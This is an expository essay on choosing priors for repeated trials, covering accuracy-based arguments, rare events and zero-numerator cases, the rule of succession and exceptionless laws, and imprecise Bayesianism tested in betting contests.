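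The credences that Pettigrew's rule recommends for a coin depend on which possibilities we consider. Suppose they are the four sequences of two tosses, and inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each sequence's credence and its truth value, which is 1 for the actual sequence and 0 for the others. Equal credences score 0.75 whichever sequence occurs. The flat prior's credences score 0.61 if the tosses match and 0.94 if they don't, so Pettigrew's rule excludes them because their worst score is higher than 0.75.

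Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that indifference as Pettigrew formulates it makes learning from experience impossible. He argues that if people should be able to learn, they have grounds for rejecting the extreme caution behind the rule. Pettigrew also considered a weighted average of the worst and best cases, which Myrvold says allows some learning, but not the kind one would expect.

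A defender could apply the rule to possible chances instead of sequences. With 101 evenly spaced chances from 0 to 1, equal credences approximate the flat prior, and one head raises the credence in another head to 0.67. But this result depends on spacing the values evenly in p rather than in p², and caution alone doesn't justify that choice.

The demand to minimize the worst case is also open to question. *Testing Minimax for Rational Ignorant Agents* (2017) notes that Pettigrew doesn't argue for it but treats the conservatism behind it as "normative bedrock". Williamson objects that if beliefs are epistemically rational whenever they fit the evidence, then someone with no evidence may believe anything coherent, and only practical considerations can require equal credences.

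In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), Pettigrew still permits the uniform prior that prevents learning, but no longer thinks that everyone without evidence must hold it. *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, by Schwarz, says that on this later view, different rational priors reflect different attitudes to epistemic risk. On that view, a cautious attitude can make a prior permissible for one person without making it the right default for everyone.

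### Konek: equal consideration

Konek (2016), in *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, looks at accuracy after the data arrive. He wants people's credences to be accurate because of their evidence, not because of a lucky hunch. In his example, a coin with a 5/7 chance of heads lands heads in ten of fourteen tosses. One person starts from the flat prior and a friend from Beta(10,4), whose mean is also 5/7. The friend ends up more accurate (an inaccuracy of 0.020, compared with 0.028), but largely because her starting guess was right.

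Konek therefore recommends the prior whose expected inaccuracy after the planned tosses varies least across the possible chances. He calls this rule MaxSen, for "maximum sensitivity". His measure of inaccuracy applies to the whole distribution over chances and gives some credit for probability placed near the true chance. Considering only Beta priors, he finds the following.

| Planned tosses | Konek's prior | Minimax prior for squared error |
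|---|---|---|
| 5 | Beta(1.2,1.2) | Beta(1.12,1.12) |
| 8 | Beta(1.45,1.45) | Beta(1.41,1.41) |
| 20 | About Beta(2,2) | Beta(2.24,2.24) |

The two columns are close because both rules are meant to keep the error nearly the same at every chance. Konek describes the result as giving the possible chances equal consideration rather than equal credence. A coin with a chance of 0.99 will very probably produce almost all heads, which will shift nearly any prior towards the truth. A nearly fair coin produces more variable results, so chances near 0.5 need more prior probability to be estimated as accurately.

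A prior whose expected inaccuracy is the same at every chance might be equally bad at every chance. Konek replies that his rule applies only to priors that satisfy the Principal Principle, and that no alternative to such a prior has a lower expected inaccuracy at every chance. But an alternative can still have a lower expected inaccuracy at most chances, as the flat prior does compared with Beta(5,5) after a hundred tosses.

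Konek also defends the dependence on planned tosses. He compares a prior to a Mars rover's landing strategy, which should depend on how much fuel is available. More tosses, like more fuel, leave more room for later correction. The comparison works for a strategy but is less convincing for a betting price. After five heads in a row, someone who planned eight tosses has a credence of 0.816 in heads on the sixth, while someone who planned twenty has 0.778. Although they have the same evidence, the first would buy a ticket on heads at 0.80 and the second would sell it.

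His answer to Fisher's objection is stronger. MaxSen gives different priors when applied to p and to √p, but the credence in heads is the average of p, not of its square root. Someone who wants an accurate credence about the next toss therefore has a reason to measure errors in p. Defenders of the flat prior can use the same reason to single out p, the chance of heads on a single toss. But that doesn't by itself justify a flat prior, because Konek also starts from p and arrives at a prior that isn't flat.

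### Why caution gives one half and little more

All these approaches agree on the first toss. Any way of setting credences has the same worst case as its mirror image, which swaps heads and tails. Under squared error or log loss, the loss from using the average of their two credences is never more than the average of their losses, so averaging can't make the worst case worse. Before any data, that average credence is 1/2.

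After one head, the symmetry is gone and the recommendations separate.

| Aim | Recommended prior | Credence after one head |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst loss over sequences | Certainty that the coin is fair | 0.500 |
| Smallest worst squared error after 100 tosses | Beta(5,5) | 0.545 |
| Konek's rule for 8 tosses | Beta(1.45,1.45) | 0.628 |
| Smallest worst total loss over 65 ticket bets | Beta(1,1) | 0.667 |
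| Smallest worst regret over a long series | Close to Jeffreys | About 0.75 |
| Smallest worst total loss over 10 ticket bets | Beta(0.44,0.44) | 0.766 |

The flat prior is in the middle of this range, which makes it a reasonable compromise for someone unsure how they will use their credences. A prior chosen for one purpose can do badly at another. Beta(5,5), the safest prior for estimating a chance after a hundred tosses, has a regret of 19.8 bits if all of them land heads, about three times the flat prior's. The Jeffreys prior is a strong alternative compromise, though. After a hundred tosses, its worst squared error is only 2% above the flat prior's, and its worst regret is 2.5 bits lower.

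## What does the flat prior imply about rare events and exceptionless laws?

In the last section, the flat prior had its worst regret on coins that always land the same way. It gives a 1% probability to chances below 1%, and 0.1% to chances below one in a thousand. That is a strong opinion to hold about plane crashes or serious side effects of drugs before seeing any data.

### When nothing has happened yet

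After n trials without a success, the flat prior gives a credence of 1/(n+2) in a success next time. The Jeffreys prior gives 1/(2n+2), about half as much, and the Haldane prior gives 0. More trials don't bring these figures closer together in proportion, because the credence is a/(s+n), and with no successes to add to a, it stays proportional to the initial a.

The next table shows the results for each prior after 20 trials without a success. The upper bound is the chance below which 95% of the updated probability lies.

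| Method | Credence in success next time | Upper 95% bound on the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 0.045 | 0.133 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Haldane prior (limit) | 0 | 0 |
| Exact confidence bound | – | 0.139 |
| Rule of three | – | 0.150 |

The *rule of three* approximates the upper 95% confidence bound on a chance as 3/n after n trials without a success. If the chance is p, the probability of no success in n trials is (1−p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. The flat prior's 95% bound equals the confidence bound for n + 1 trials without a success, so the two are close.

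Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that none of these default priors suits such data. All are symmetric, so they put half their probability on chances above 0.5, which nobody believes about a rare side effect. In one of their examples, the standard contrast agent used in radiology causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. With the flat prior, the credence that the next patient will react is 1/169, or 0.59%, about four times the known risk of the old agent. The two figures would match only after about 665 patients had received the new agent without a reaction.

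Winkler and colleagues instead suggest a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% probability that the new risk is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both judgments. Updating it on the 167 patients gives a 0.022% probability of a reaction, with an upper bound of 0.11%.

This prior seems to go too far the other way. The old agent would produce a clean record in 167 patients 78% of the time, so the record is weak evidence that the new one is safer, yet the credence falls to a seventh of the old risk. This happens because the small first parameter puts half of the prior's probability on chances below about one in 700 million. Beta(1,666) has the same mean but gives a credence of 0.12% after the same record. Winkler and colleagues themselves show how sensitive the results are to the first parameter when there are no successes.

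Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen defend the flat prior for data of this kind. They compared it with its rivals in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008), and *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) supports it among the non-informative priors. One reason to agree is that the Jeffreys prior makes unbroken runs more probable in advance, as it did for ten tosses. It gives 20 failures in a row a probability of 12.5%, compared with 4.8% for the flat prior.

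The two positions are compatible. Someone who knows the old agent's record should use it, and the flat prior can still be the best default for someone who knows nothing comparable.

In a second example from Winkler and colleagues, the choice of prior matters even after a large number of trials. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected one baby in 250,000, and the test detected 99.9% of cases. The probability that Casey had it therefore depended on the rate of false positives, of which there had been none. That probability is 4.9% with the flat prior, 9.4% with the Jeffreys prior, and 100% with the Haldane prior. The three researchers used Beta(1,999), based on what they and medical experts knew about the test, and got 5.3%.

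They also point out that a "cautious" estimate could falsely reassure a parent, because using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate lowers the probability of disease to about 2%. A diagnosis should use the credence in a false positive, not an upper bound on its chance.

### What counts as one trial?

A coin toss is an obvious trial, but a dam can fail at any moment. Anyone who applies the flat prior to dams therefore has to divide time into trials, and the answer depends on how they divide it.

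| Length of a trial | Probability of the event in the first year | Probability in the next year, after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1/2 | 8.3% |
| One month | 12/13 | 9.0% |
| One day | 365/366 | 9.1% |

Fisher's objection matters in practice here, because a prior that is flat over the monthly chance is not flat over the yearly chance. Huemer and Konek gave reasons for singling out the chance of heads on one toss, but those reasons don't apply to time, which has no natural unit.

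If each trial lasts a time c, the flat prior's probability that nothing happens during a time T is c/(c+T). The event therefore has a probability of 1/2 of happening within the first trial, however long a trial is, so choosing the trial length sets the median waiting time. After a time t without the event, the probability that it happens within a further time T is T/(c+t+T). The choice of c matters little once t is much longer than c, which is why the last column of the table varies so little.

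The remedy is to choose the c in Beta(1,c) deliberately. Someone who thinks an event has an even chance of happening within a century can use Beta(1,100) with yearly trials or Beta(1,1200) with monthly ones, and both give the same probabilities.

In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson rejects the flat prior partly on these grounds. He estimates when researchers will build programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. If serious work began in 1956 and each year is a trial, the flat prior gives a 50% probability of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year probability is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. Davidson finds such early optimism implausible for an ambitious research project, and thinks it also inflates later forecasts. He prefers a first-year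 probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, based on comparison with other technologies. After 64 years without success, the flat prior gives a 20% probability of success by 2036, while a first-year probability of 1/300, equivalent to Beta(1,299), gives 4%.

In *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939, Harold Jeffreys recommends spreading belief evenly over the logarithm of an unknown quantity that can take any positive value, such as the rate at which an event occurs. The unit of measurement then makes no difference. But if the event has never happened, this rule has the same defect as the Haldane prior and gives the event a credence of zero, however short the period of observation. Physicists who count rare events run into this problem too. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, finds no acceptable treatment of a zero count in classical statistics and compares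 several uniform and reference priors.

### The sunrise

An unbroken run of successes raises the same problem at the other end of the scale. The flat prior gives n successes in n trials a probability of 1/(n+1), and N successes in N trials a probability of 1/(N+1). After n successes, the probability that all N trials will succeed is therefore

(n+1)/(N+1)

Under a flat prior, after ten successes in ten trials, the credence that the eleventh will succeed is 0.917, but the credence that the next eleven will all succeed is only 1/2. Given that the first n trials succeeded, the probability that all N will succeed approaches zero as N grows, so no finite run of successes supports a law that holds without exception. This is true of every Beta prior, even Beta(100,1), which strongly favors high chances and makes that probability (n+100)/(N+100).

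The best-known example is the sunrise. David Hume wrote in 1739 that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would appear ridiculous. Price disagreed in his appendix to Bayes's essay, where he imagined a person new to the world who watches the sun return each day. Laplace later took recorded history to cover 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1.

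Critics have mocked this calculation ever since, but Zabell points out that they usually leave out Laplace's next sentence, which warns that the odds are "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Laplace meant his figure only for a person who knows nothing except how many times the sun has risen. Price had similarly warned that his results assumed total ignorance of nature.

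Even for such a person, the flat prior's longer forecasts look strange. By Zabell's calculation, after 5,000 years of sunrises it gives a probability of only 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years. The answer is close to 5,000/9,000 whether one counts trials in days or years.

### Broad's objection

Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, used this formula to argue that probability alone can't justify belief in laws of nature. He began with a bag of counters that works like Prevost and L'Huilier's urn. If all the counters drawn so far are white, the formula gives the probability that every counter in the bag is white, which can become high because a person can draw most of them. But nobody can observe more than a tiny fraction of all the crows that will ever live, so the probability that all crows are black stays "vanishingly small".

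Suppose there are a million crows, and observers have seen a thousand, all black. The probability that all million are black is about 0.1%. Broad added that real samples are worse than draws from a bag, because nobody can observe future crows or those in unexplored places. If observers could have met only half of the million, his formula reduces the probability to about one in 250 million. This second step assumes that the crows within reach provide no evidence about the rest, which someone who expects crows to resemble each other would deny.

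Broad allowed induction a modest role in predicting the next few cases, but he concluded that confidence in laws needs a further premise about the physical world, which he found very hard to state.

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys replied a year later in *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability* (1919). They questioned the assumption that all compositions of the bag are equally probable. Similar things tend to occur together, so a bag with only white balls or no white balls is more probable beforehand than a particular mixture. They also thought that most generalizations don't need to hold without exception. Even on the flat prior, seeing a thousand crows that are all black makes it nearly certain that at least 99% of crows are black. People who say that crows are black usually mean no more than this, since they know that albinos exist.

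For laws that allow no exceptions, Wrinch and Jeffreys accepted Broad's argument and agreed that "some further datum is required". One possibility they mention is a prior conviction that either everything of some kind has one property or everything of that kind has another. A single observation could then establish the law.

### A lump of probability on the law

A later remedy was to give the law a share of the prior probability. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) trace this idea to a 1921 paper by Wrinch and Jeffreys, and credit Haldane with being the first to derive a concrete rule from it, in 1932. They also correct a slip in his published formula. The rule is unrelated to the Beta(0,0) prior also named after him.

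Suppose that someone puts half of their belief on p = 1 and spreads the other half evenly over all the chances from 0 to 1. The law predicts n successes in n trials with certainty, while the flat part gives them a probability of 1/(n+1). A run of n successes therefore multiplies the odds on the law by n+1. Starting from even odds, the probability of the law becomes

(n+1)/(n+2)

This is the same number as in the rule of succession, but it now applies to all future trials instead of only the next one. The credence in a single further success is higher still, at 1 − 1/(n+2)². After ten successes, the law has a probability of 0.917 and the next success has a probability of 0.993. A run of eleven more successes has a probability of 0.958, compared with 1/2 under the flat prior. With a smaller lump, the law's probability takes longer to grow. If it starts at 1%, it reaches 50% after 98 successes.

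The lump also does little harm if the law is false. One failure refutes the law, and the person then has the same beliefs as someone who started from the flat prior. A Kelly bettor with the lump in effect bets half of the starting money according to the flat prior, and so always ends up with at least half of what the flat prior alone would have produced. After a hundred successes in a row, this bettor would be 51 times as rich as one with the flat prior.

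Not everyone has accepted the remedy. Some reply that the flat prior is right and no finite experience can make a universal law probable, which Zabell calls "stonewalling". Augustus De Morgan, who popularized Laplace's work in England, gave this reply in 1838, but by 1847 he described the rule's probabilities as minimums that other knowledge could increase. Some statisticians still hesitate to give laws their own share of the prior probability. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* attributes their hesitation to unfamiliarity with this history.

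Zabell argues against stonewalling that a prior probability of zero is not neutral, because it amounts to certainty that the law is false. That slightly overstates the point, since the flat prior gives zero probability to every exact chance, including 0.5, and its holder need not think each of them impossible. Wrinch and Jeffreys objected in 1919 to using the same number for the impossible and the infinitesimal. But the practical effect is the same, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Someone who thinks the law might be true, and wants to be able to learn this, can't start from the flat prior.

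The sunrise example also shows the danger of putting a lump of prior probability on an exceptionless law. If half of the prior probability goes to the law that the sun always rises, Laplace's data leave only about one chance in 1.8 million that the law is false. Yet astronomers expect the sun to burn out in several billion years. The near certainty comes from leaving out of the comparison a law that holds for a very long time and then fails. That law predicts the same record so far as one that never fails, so the record can't distinguish between them.

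Wagenmakers and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that p = 1 still allows exceptions if p is the long-run frequency. A sequence of nine failures followed only by successes has a long-run success frequency of 1. Composite numbers also have a long-run frequency of 1 among the whole numbers, although there are infinitely many primes. To express a law without exceptions, the prior has to put its lump of probability on the unbroken sequence of successes itself.

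### Indifference between hypotheses

Jeffreys considered the lump consistent with impartiality. In *Theory of Probability*, he gives equal prior probabilities to an existing law and to a version with one more adjustable number, to express that there are no grounds for expecting the extra number to be needed. The hypothesis that the chance is some unknown p has one more adjustable number than the law that p = 1. Dividing belief equally between the two applies the principle of indifference to hypotheses instead of chances. Jeffreys thought that Bayes and Laplace were right to use a uniform prior for sampling, but that their successors were wrong to treat it as the rule for every problem. He compared this to supposing that an oven that has once cooked roast beef can never cook anything else.

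The difficulty is that the hypotheses can be listed in several ways. Giving "always" and "not always" equal probability favors success before the first trial. A person who wants to treat success and failure alike must also assign some probability to p = 0 itself, and can then divide the probability in at least two ways.

| Starting belief | Credence in success at first | After one success | After ten successes | Probability of "always" after ten |
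|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior only | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.917 | 0 |
| 1/2 always, 1/2 flat | 0.750 | 0.889 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| 1/3 always, 1/3 never, 1/3 flat | 0.500 | 0.889 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| 1/4 always, 1/4 never, 1/2 flat | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.987 | 0.846 |

Jeffreys proposed the division into thirds in 1933, for a finite population. The division into quarters first splits belief equally between "there is a law" and "there is no law", and then splits the first half equally between the two possible laws. Both are reasonable ways to be indifferent, but they differ most after one success, when the choice matters most to a bettor. The list of possibilities could also be longer. The Greek physician Galen, whom Wagenmakers and colleagues credit with an early version of the idea, distinguished things that happen always, usually, half the time and rarely. For a coin, a lump of probability on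 p = 1/2 is at least as natural as one on p = 1.

Indifference also can't extend to every possible law. Jeffreys noted that the number of possible laws is unlimited, so equal prior probabilities would leave each with an infinitesimal probability that no evidence could raise. He therefore favored simpler laws, giving lower prior probabilities to those with more adjustable quantities, and kept equal probabilities only for the two hypotheses under test.

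Symmetry arguments can allow a prior to put lumps of probability on exceptionless laws, but they don't fix the size of the lumps. In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers extended Carnap's methods by letting predictions depend on how many kinds of outcome had appeared so far, as well as on the counts. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, the resulting priors can include such lumps, which last until a second kind of outcome appears. Choosing their size still takes judgment about the particular trials. Anyone who has looked at both sides of an ordinary coin has good reason to put very little probability on "always heads", and shouldn't be two thirds sure of it after one toss lands heads. Jaynes's chemist, who sees one sample of a compound dissolve, has good reason to start with a large lump.

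## Should an ignorant reasoner use many priors instead of one?

Someone with a symmetric prior starts with a credence of 1/2 in heads. If the coin then lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, their credence is still 1/2, although they know much more about the coin. Critics of ordinary Bayesianism object that this number reflects only the *balance* of the evidence (which side it favors) and not its *weight* (how much of it there is). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces the distinction to Keynes, among others.

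Someone with a flat prior can reply that the weight of the evidence shows up in the spread of their belief over chances rather than in their credence in heads. Babic and colleagues' comparison of Beta(2,2) with Beta(100,100) suggests this reply. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, someone who started with a flat prior holds Beta(51,51) and is 95% sure that the chance of heads lies between about 0.40 and 0.60.

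The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a single prior can mark the difference in this way, but notes that this doesn't justify preferring to bet on a coin known to be fair rather than an unknown one. Expected profit on one toss depends only on the credence in heads, which is 1/2 for both coins. Yet many people do prefer bets with known chances. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse.

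It isn't clear that a bettor should act on this preference. If they can choose which side of the unknown coin to back, they can toss a fair coin to decide. Their chance of winning is then exactly 1/2, whatever the unknown coin's chance of heads.

Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, also claim that someone with a flat prior is almost certain that about 2,500 of 5,000 tosses will land heads. This is wrong because a flat prior makes every number of heads equally probable. But a flat prior does imply other definite opinions, such as a probability of 2/3 that the first two tosses will match.

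### A committee of priors

Imprecise Bayesians, including the statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce, represent a person's opinion by a set of priors. They update each prior separately by Bayes' rule, so the person's credence in heads is a range instead of a single number. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* quotes Joyce's view that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

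One of Walley's models contains every Beta prior of a fixed size. If the size is 2, a can take any value between 0 and 2, and b is 2−a. After h heads in n tosses, the credences (a+h)/(n+2) fill the range from

h/(n+2) to (h+2)/(n+2)

Before any tosses, the range runs from 0 to 1. After seven heads in ten tosses, it runs from 7/12 to 9/12, with the flat prior's 8/12 in the middle. The position of the range reflects the balance of the evidence, and its width, 2/(n+2) after n tosses, reflects the weight. For priors of size s, the width is s/(n+s), so the range narrows more slowly when the priors are larger.

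| Set of priors | Before any toss | After 7 heads in 10 | After 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior alone | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| All Beta priors of size 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.699 to 0.701 |
| Beta(1,99) to Beta(99,1) | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.073 to 0.964 | 0.637 to 0.726 |
| All Beta priors of every size | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

### Why the largest set never learns

The last row of the table is an example of *belief inertia*. Someone who knows nothing about a coin seems to have no reason to leave any prior out of the set, but if the set contains every prior, evidence can't narrow its range of credences. Suppose the coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000. Beta(4900,100) then becomes Beta(5400,600), which gives a credence of 0.9 in heads. For any other credence between 0 and 1, the set contains some prior that produces it from the same data.

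Joyce accepts this result because he thinks learning requires some prior view about how data should change one's opinion. He writes, "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance" (quoted in Vallinder 2018, *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*). He also mentions that people who disagree could avoid the result by excluding priors with extreme means and priors that give no probability to some interval of chances.

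Vallinder proves that these restrictions don't help. If the prior means can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, every credence in that range remains possible after any sequence of tosses. For example, after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, Beta(3500,500), which has a mean of 0.875, gives a credence of 0.8. His own example of a set that allows learning fails for the same reason. It requires a to be between b/m and mb for some fixed number m, which limits the prior mean but not the prior size.

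Limiting the size of the priors does work, because if none is larger than S, the range after n tosses can't be wider than S/(n+S). Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, similarly argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. But the principle that put every prior into the set gives no way to choose S. Vallinder thinks that an imprecise Bayesian must either accept that the choice of set is largely subjective or add something to the theory, such as weights on the priors that change with the evidence.

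Peden (2024), in *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, presses this point against people who think beliefs should depend only on evidence. His example is an alien coin with an unfamiliar shape. To avoid inertia, someone might start with a range from δ to 1−δ, where δ is tiny, and exclude priors that treat past tosses as irrelevant. But no evidence about the coin determines δ, and the restriction makes the person confident that the tosses in a long enough series won't all land on the same side. Peden prefers Kyburg's system, which derives ranges from information about frequencies and can start with the range from 0 to 1 without inertia. He still thinks imprecise Bayesianism may often be the best practical way to revise beliefs, because it is easier to compute.

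### White's coin puzzle

Roger White, who also defends the principle of indifference, argues that imprecise credences can respond to evidence absurdly. Suppose you have no idea whether a claim is true. White writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin's markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. He tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up.

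The coin has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Let x be a committee member's initial credence in the claim. The probability that the coin lands heads with the claim facing up is x/2, and the probability that it lands tails with the claim facing up is (1−x)/2. The member's new credence in heads is therefore

(x/2) / [x/2 + (1−x)/2] = x

If x takes every value from 0 to 1, the person's credence in heads spreads from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, which statisticians call *dilation*. The same happens if the denial faces up, because each member's credence then becomes 1−x. White objects that the person knows in advance they will end up with this range, so they should apparently have it already. But they also know that the coin is fair, so their credence should be 1/2.

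Joyce replies that the range leaves out part of the person's opinion. A member who was 90% sure of the claim has a credence in heads of 0.9 if the claim faces up and 0.1 if the denial does. These results are equally probable, so this member's expected future credence is 1/2, as it should be. The same is true of every other member. The range is the same whichever side faces up, but the individual credences within it are distributed differently among the members.

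This reply shows that no committee member is inconsistent, but dilation still has a practical drawback. Before looking, the person would buy a ticket on heads at 0.40. After looking, they might refuse it if they are cautious, so they could prefer not to look even though looking is free. A theorem by I. J. Good rules out this preference for someone with a single prior who maximizes expected profit. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, accepts that the theorem fails for imprecise credences and proposes other principles to express the value of evidence.

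### Nine ways to bet with a range

In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis tested imprecise Bayesianism in the ticket market from their earlier contests. They used the same five chances of heads, and each run had 1,000 games, with four new tosses before the bet in each game. One bettor had a flat prior, and the others used sets of priors with nine different decision rules. The sets included priors biased towards heads and priors biased towards tails.

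*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024), a companion study with the same kind of game, uses a set of priors running from Beta(1,99) to Beta(99,1). It illustrates seven decision rules with a coin that has landed heads 24 times in 25 and a ticket priced at 0.55. The flat prior gives a credence of 0.926 in heads, so its holder buys. The imprecise bettors' credences run from 0.2 to 0.984, so whether they buy depends on their decision rule.

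| Rule | What the bettor does | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Picks the option with the best worst-case expected profit | Abstains |
| Regret | Minimizes the largest expected shortfall from the best option | Abstains |
| Pessimist | Gives the worst expected profit 3/4 of the weight and the best 1/4 | Abstains |
| Opportunity-risk | Moves from the worst case towards the average as the range narrows | Abstains |
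| Optimist | Gives the best expected profit 3/4 of the weight and the worst 1/4 | Bets on heads |
| Maximum entropy | Uses the credence in the range closest to 1/2 | Bets on tails |
| Dominance | Chooses at random among options that no other clearly beats | Any of the three |

In the nine-rule contest, the flat-prior bettor had the highest average profit over all the games and chances. It consistently beat every imprecise bettor when the coin was strongly biased. At other chances, some imprecise bettors matched it, but none did better. It also ended with a loss less often than any imprecise bettor. Radzvilas and colleagues explain that the imprecise bettors learned more slowly, so they more often bet on the wrong side or missed a profitable bet. Those who abstained also had fewer early winnings to cover later losses.

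In the companion study, when the chance was 0.9, someone who knew it would have bet on heads in about 900 of the 1,000 games. The flat-prior bettor did so in 899 and the Optimist in 869. The Maximin bettor bet on heads in 830, bet on tails in 93 and abstained from 77.

The width of the range determines how often a Maximin bettor abstains, because the bettor abstains whenever the price falls inside it. After n tosses, this happens with probability 98/(100+n). Adding these probabilities over 1,000 games gives 77 expected abstentions, about eight of them in the first ten games.

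The Dominance bettor chose at random in those games. Choosing at random among heads, tails and abstaining has an expected profit of zero at any price, so this bettor earned about as much on average as the Maximin bettor. But its random bets added risk, and it had a net loss far more often than any other bettor.

### Does another way of updating help?

The companion study tried to speed up learning with *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which divides belief among "heads", "tails" and an uncommitted remainder. The bettors began with 0.01 on heads, 0.01 on tails and 0.98 uncommitted. They combined these weights with the evidence from the tosses by multiplying the two sets of weights, removing contradictory combinations and rescaling the rest. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, their range was 0.206 to 0.976, only slightly narrower than the imprecise Bayesians'. Profits were practically the same under every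 decision rule.

The design made this outcome almost inevitable. Radzvilas and colleagues calculated the weight of the evidence from the same extreme priors, Beta(1,99) and Beta(99,1), so combining that weight with a starting point that was 98% uncommitted could hardly change it. The result shows that this combination rule doesn't fix a slow set of priors, but it is weak evidence about Dempster–Shafer bettors who treat the tosses differently.

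Peden and colleagues tested another rule, Alpha Cut, which discards priors that predicted the data much worse than the best prior in the set. This lets a bettor learn even when starting with the largest set. Their version kept a prior only if the probability it gave the data was at least 75% of the probability given by the best prior. With the set from Beta(1,99) to Beta(99,1) and the Optimist rule, the bettor using Alpha Cut did no better overall than an ordinary imprecise Bayesian.

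Alpha Cut also has odd consequences. After a single head, the bettor's range for heads is 0.743 to 0.990, which excludes a fair coin. After three heads in four tosses, the bettor would pay 0.60 for a ticket on heads and 0.60 for one on tails. The two tickets cost 1.20 and together pay 1.

One of the interval-based bettors that matched the flat prior in the 2023 contest started with a range of 0 to 1 and used 50% confidence intervals and the Optimist rule. This approach, based on Kyburg's system, avoids both inertia and slow learning. But someone who updates this way can accept a series of bets over time that guarantees a loss, which a Bayesian with a single prior can't do.

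### How much depends on the width of the set

Radzvilas and colleagues found that a more varied set of priors represents ignorance better but leads to worse bets, a conflict they call the *ambiguity dilemma*. Peden and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower set, such as one from Beta(1,2) to Beta(2,1), would lead to better bets, but think it would represent the bettor's ignorance less well.

We can use Walley's model to check how much the result depends on the set of priors. An Optimist bets on heads whenever the price is below the middle of their range. For the set from Beta(1,99) to Beta(99,1), the middle is (h+50)/(n+100), so the Optimist bets exactly like someone with a single Beta(50,50) prior. For Walley's set of size 2, the middle is (h+1)/(n+2), which is equivalent to using a flat prior.

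The following table gives expected losses relative to a bettor who knows the chance. That bettor would earn 410 over 1,000 games when the chance is 0.9 and 250 when it is 0.5.

| Bettor | First 5 games, chance 0.9 | 1,000 games, chance 0.9 | 1,000 games, chance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Size 2 set, Optimist | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Size 2 set, Maximin | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
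| Beta(1,99) to Beta(99,1), Optimist | 0.62 | 3.1 | 0.15 |
| Beta(1,99) to Beta(99,1), Maximin | 1.56 | 7.8 | 4.8 |

With the smaller prior size, even the cautious Maximin bettor is close to the flat-prior bettor, and would abstain from only about three of the 1,000 games. Most of the imprecise bettors' disadvantage therefore comes from using priors worth 100 imaginary tosses. The choice of coins matters too. By these formulas, the Optimist with the larger priors would very slightly beat the flat-prior bettor over 1,000 games if the chance were between about 0.40 and 0.60.

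This weakens the ambiguity dilemma, because Walley's set learns much faster without being narrower at the start. Its initial credences in heads run from 0 to 1, while those of the slower set run from 0.01 to 0.99. Walley's set therefore represents ignorance about the first toss at least as well.

A defender of the dilemma could answer that a prior size of 2 is an opinion about how closely the tosses resemble each other. Every prior in Walley's set gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the first two tosses will match, and a completely ignorant person has no basis for that. But a size of 100 is just as much an opinion, and a bettor whose set includes every size never learns from the tosses. With many priors, the bettor doesn't have to choose a prior mean, but they still have to choose a prior size, or at least a limit on it.

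### When tosses cost money and dealers know more

The contests let everyone see every toss, so a bettor who abstained still learned. Caution does much more harm in the earlier example where the ticket always costs 0.5 and only buyers see how the coin lands. A Maximin bettor with Walley's set declines the first ticket because the lowest credence in the set is close to zero. They then learn nothing, so they decline every later ticket.

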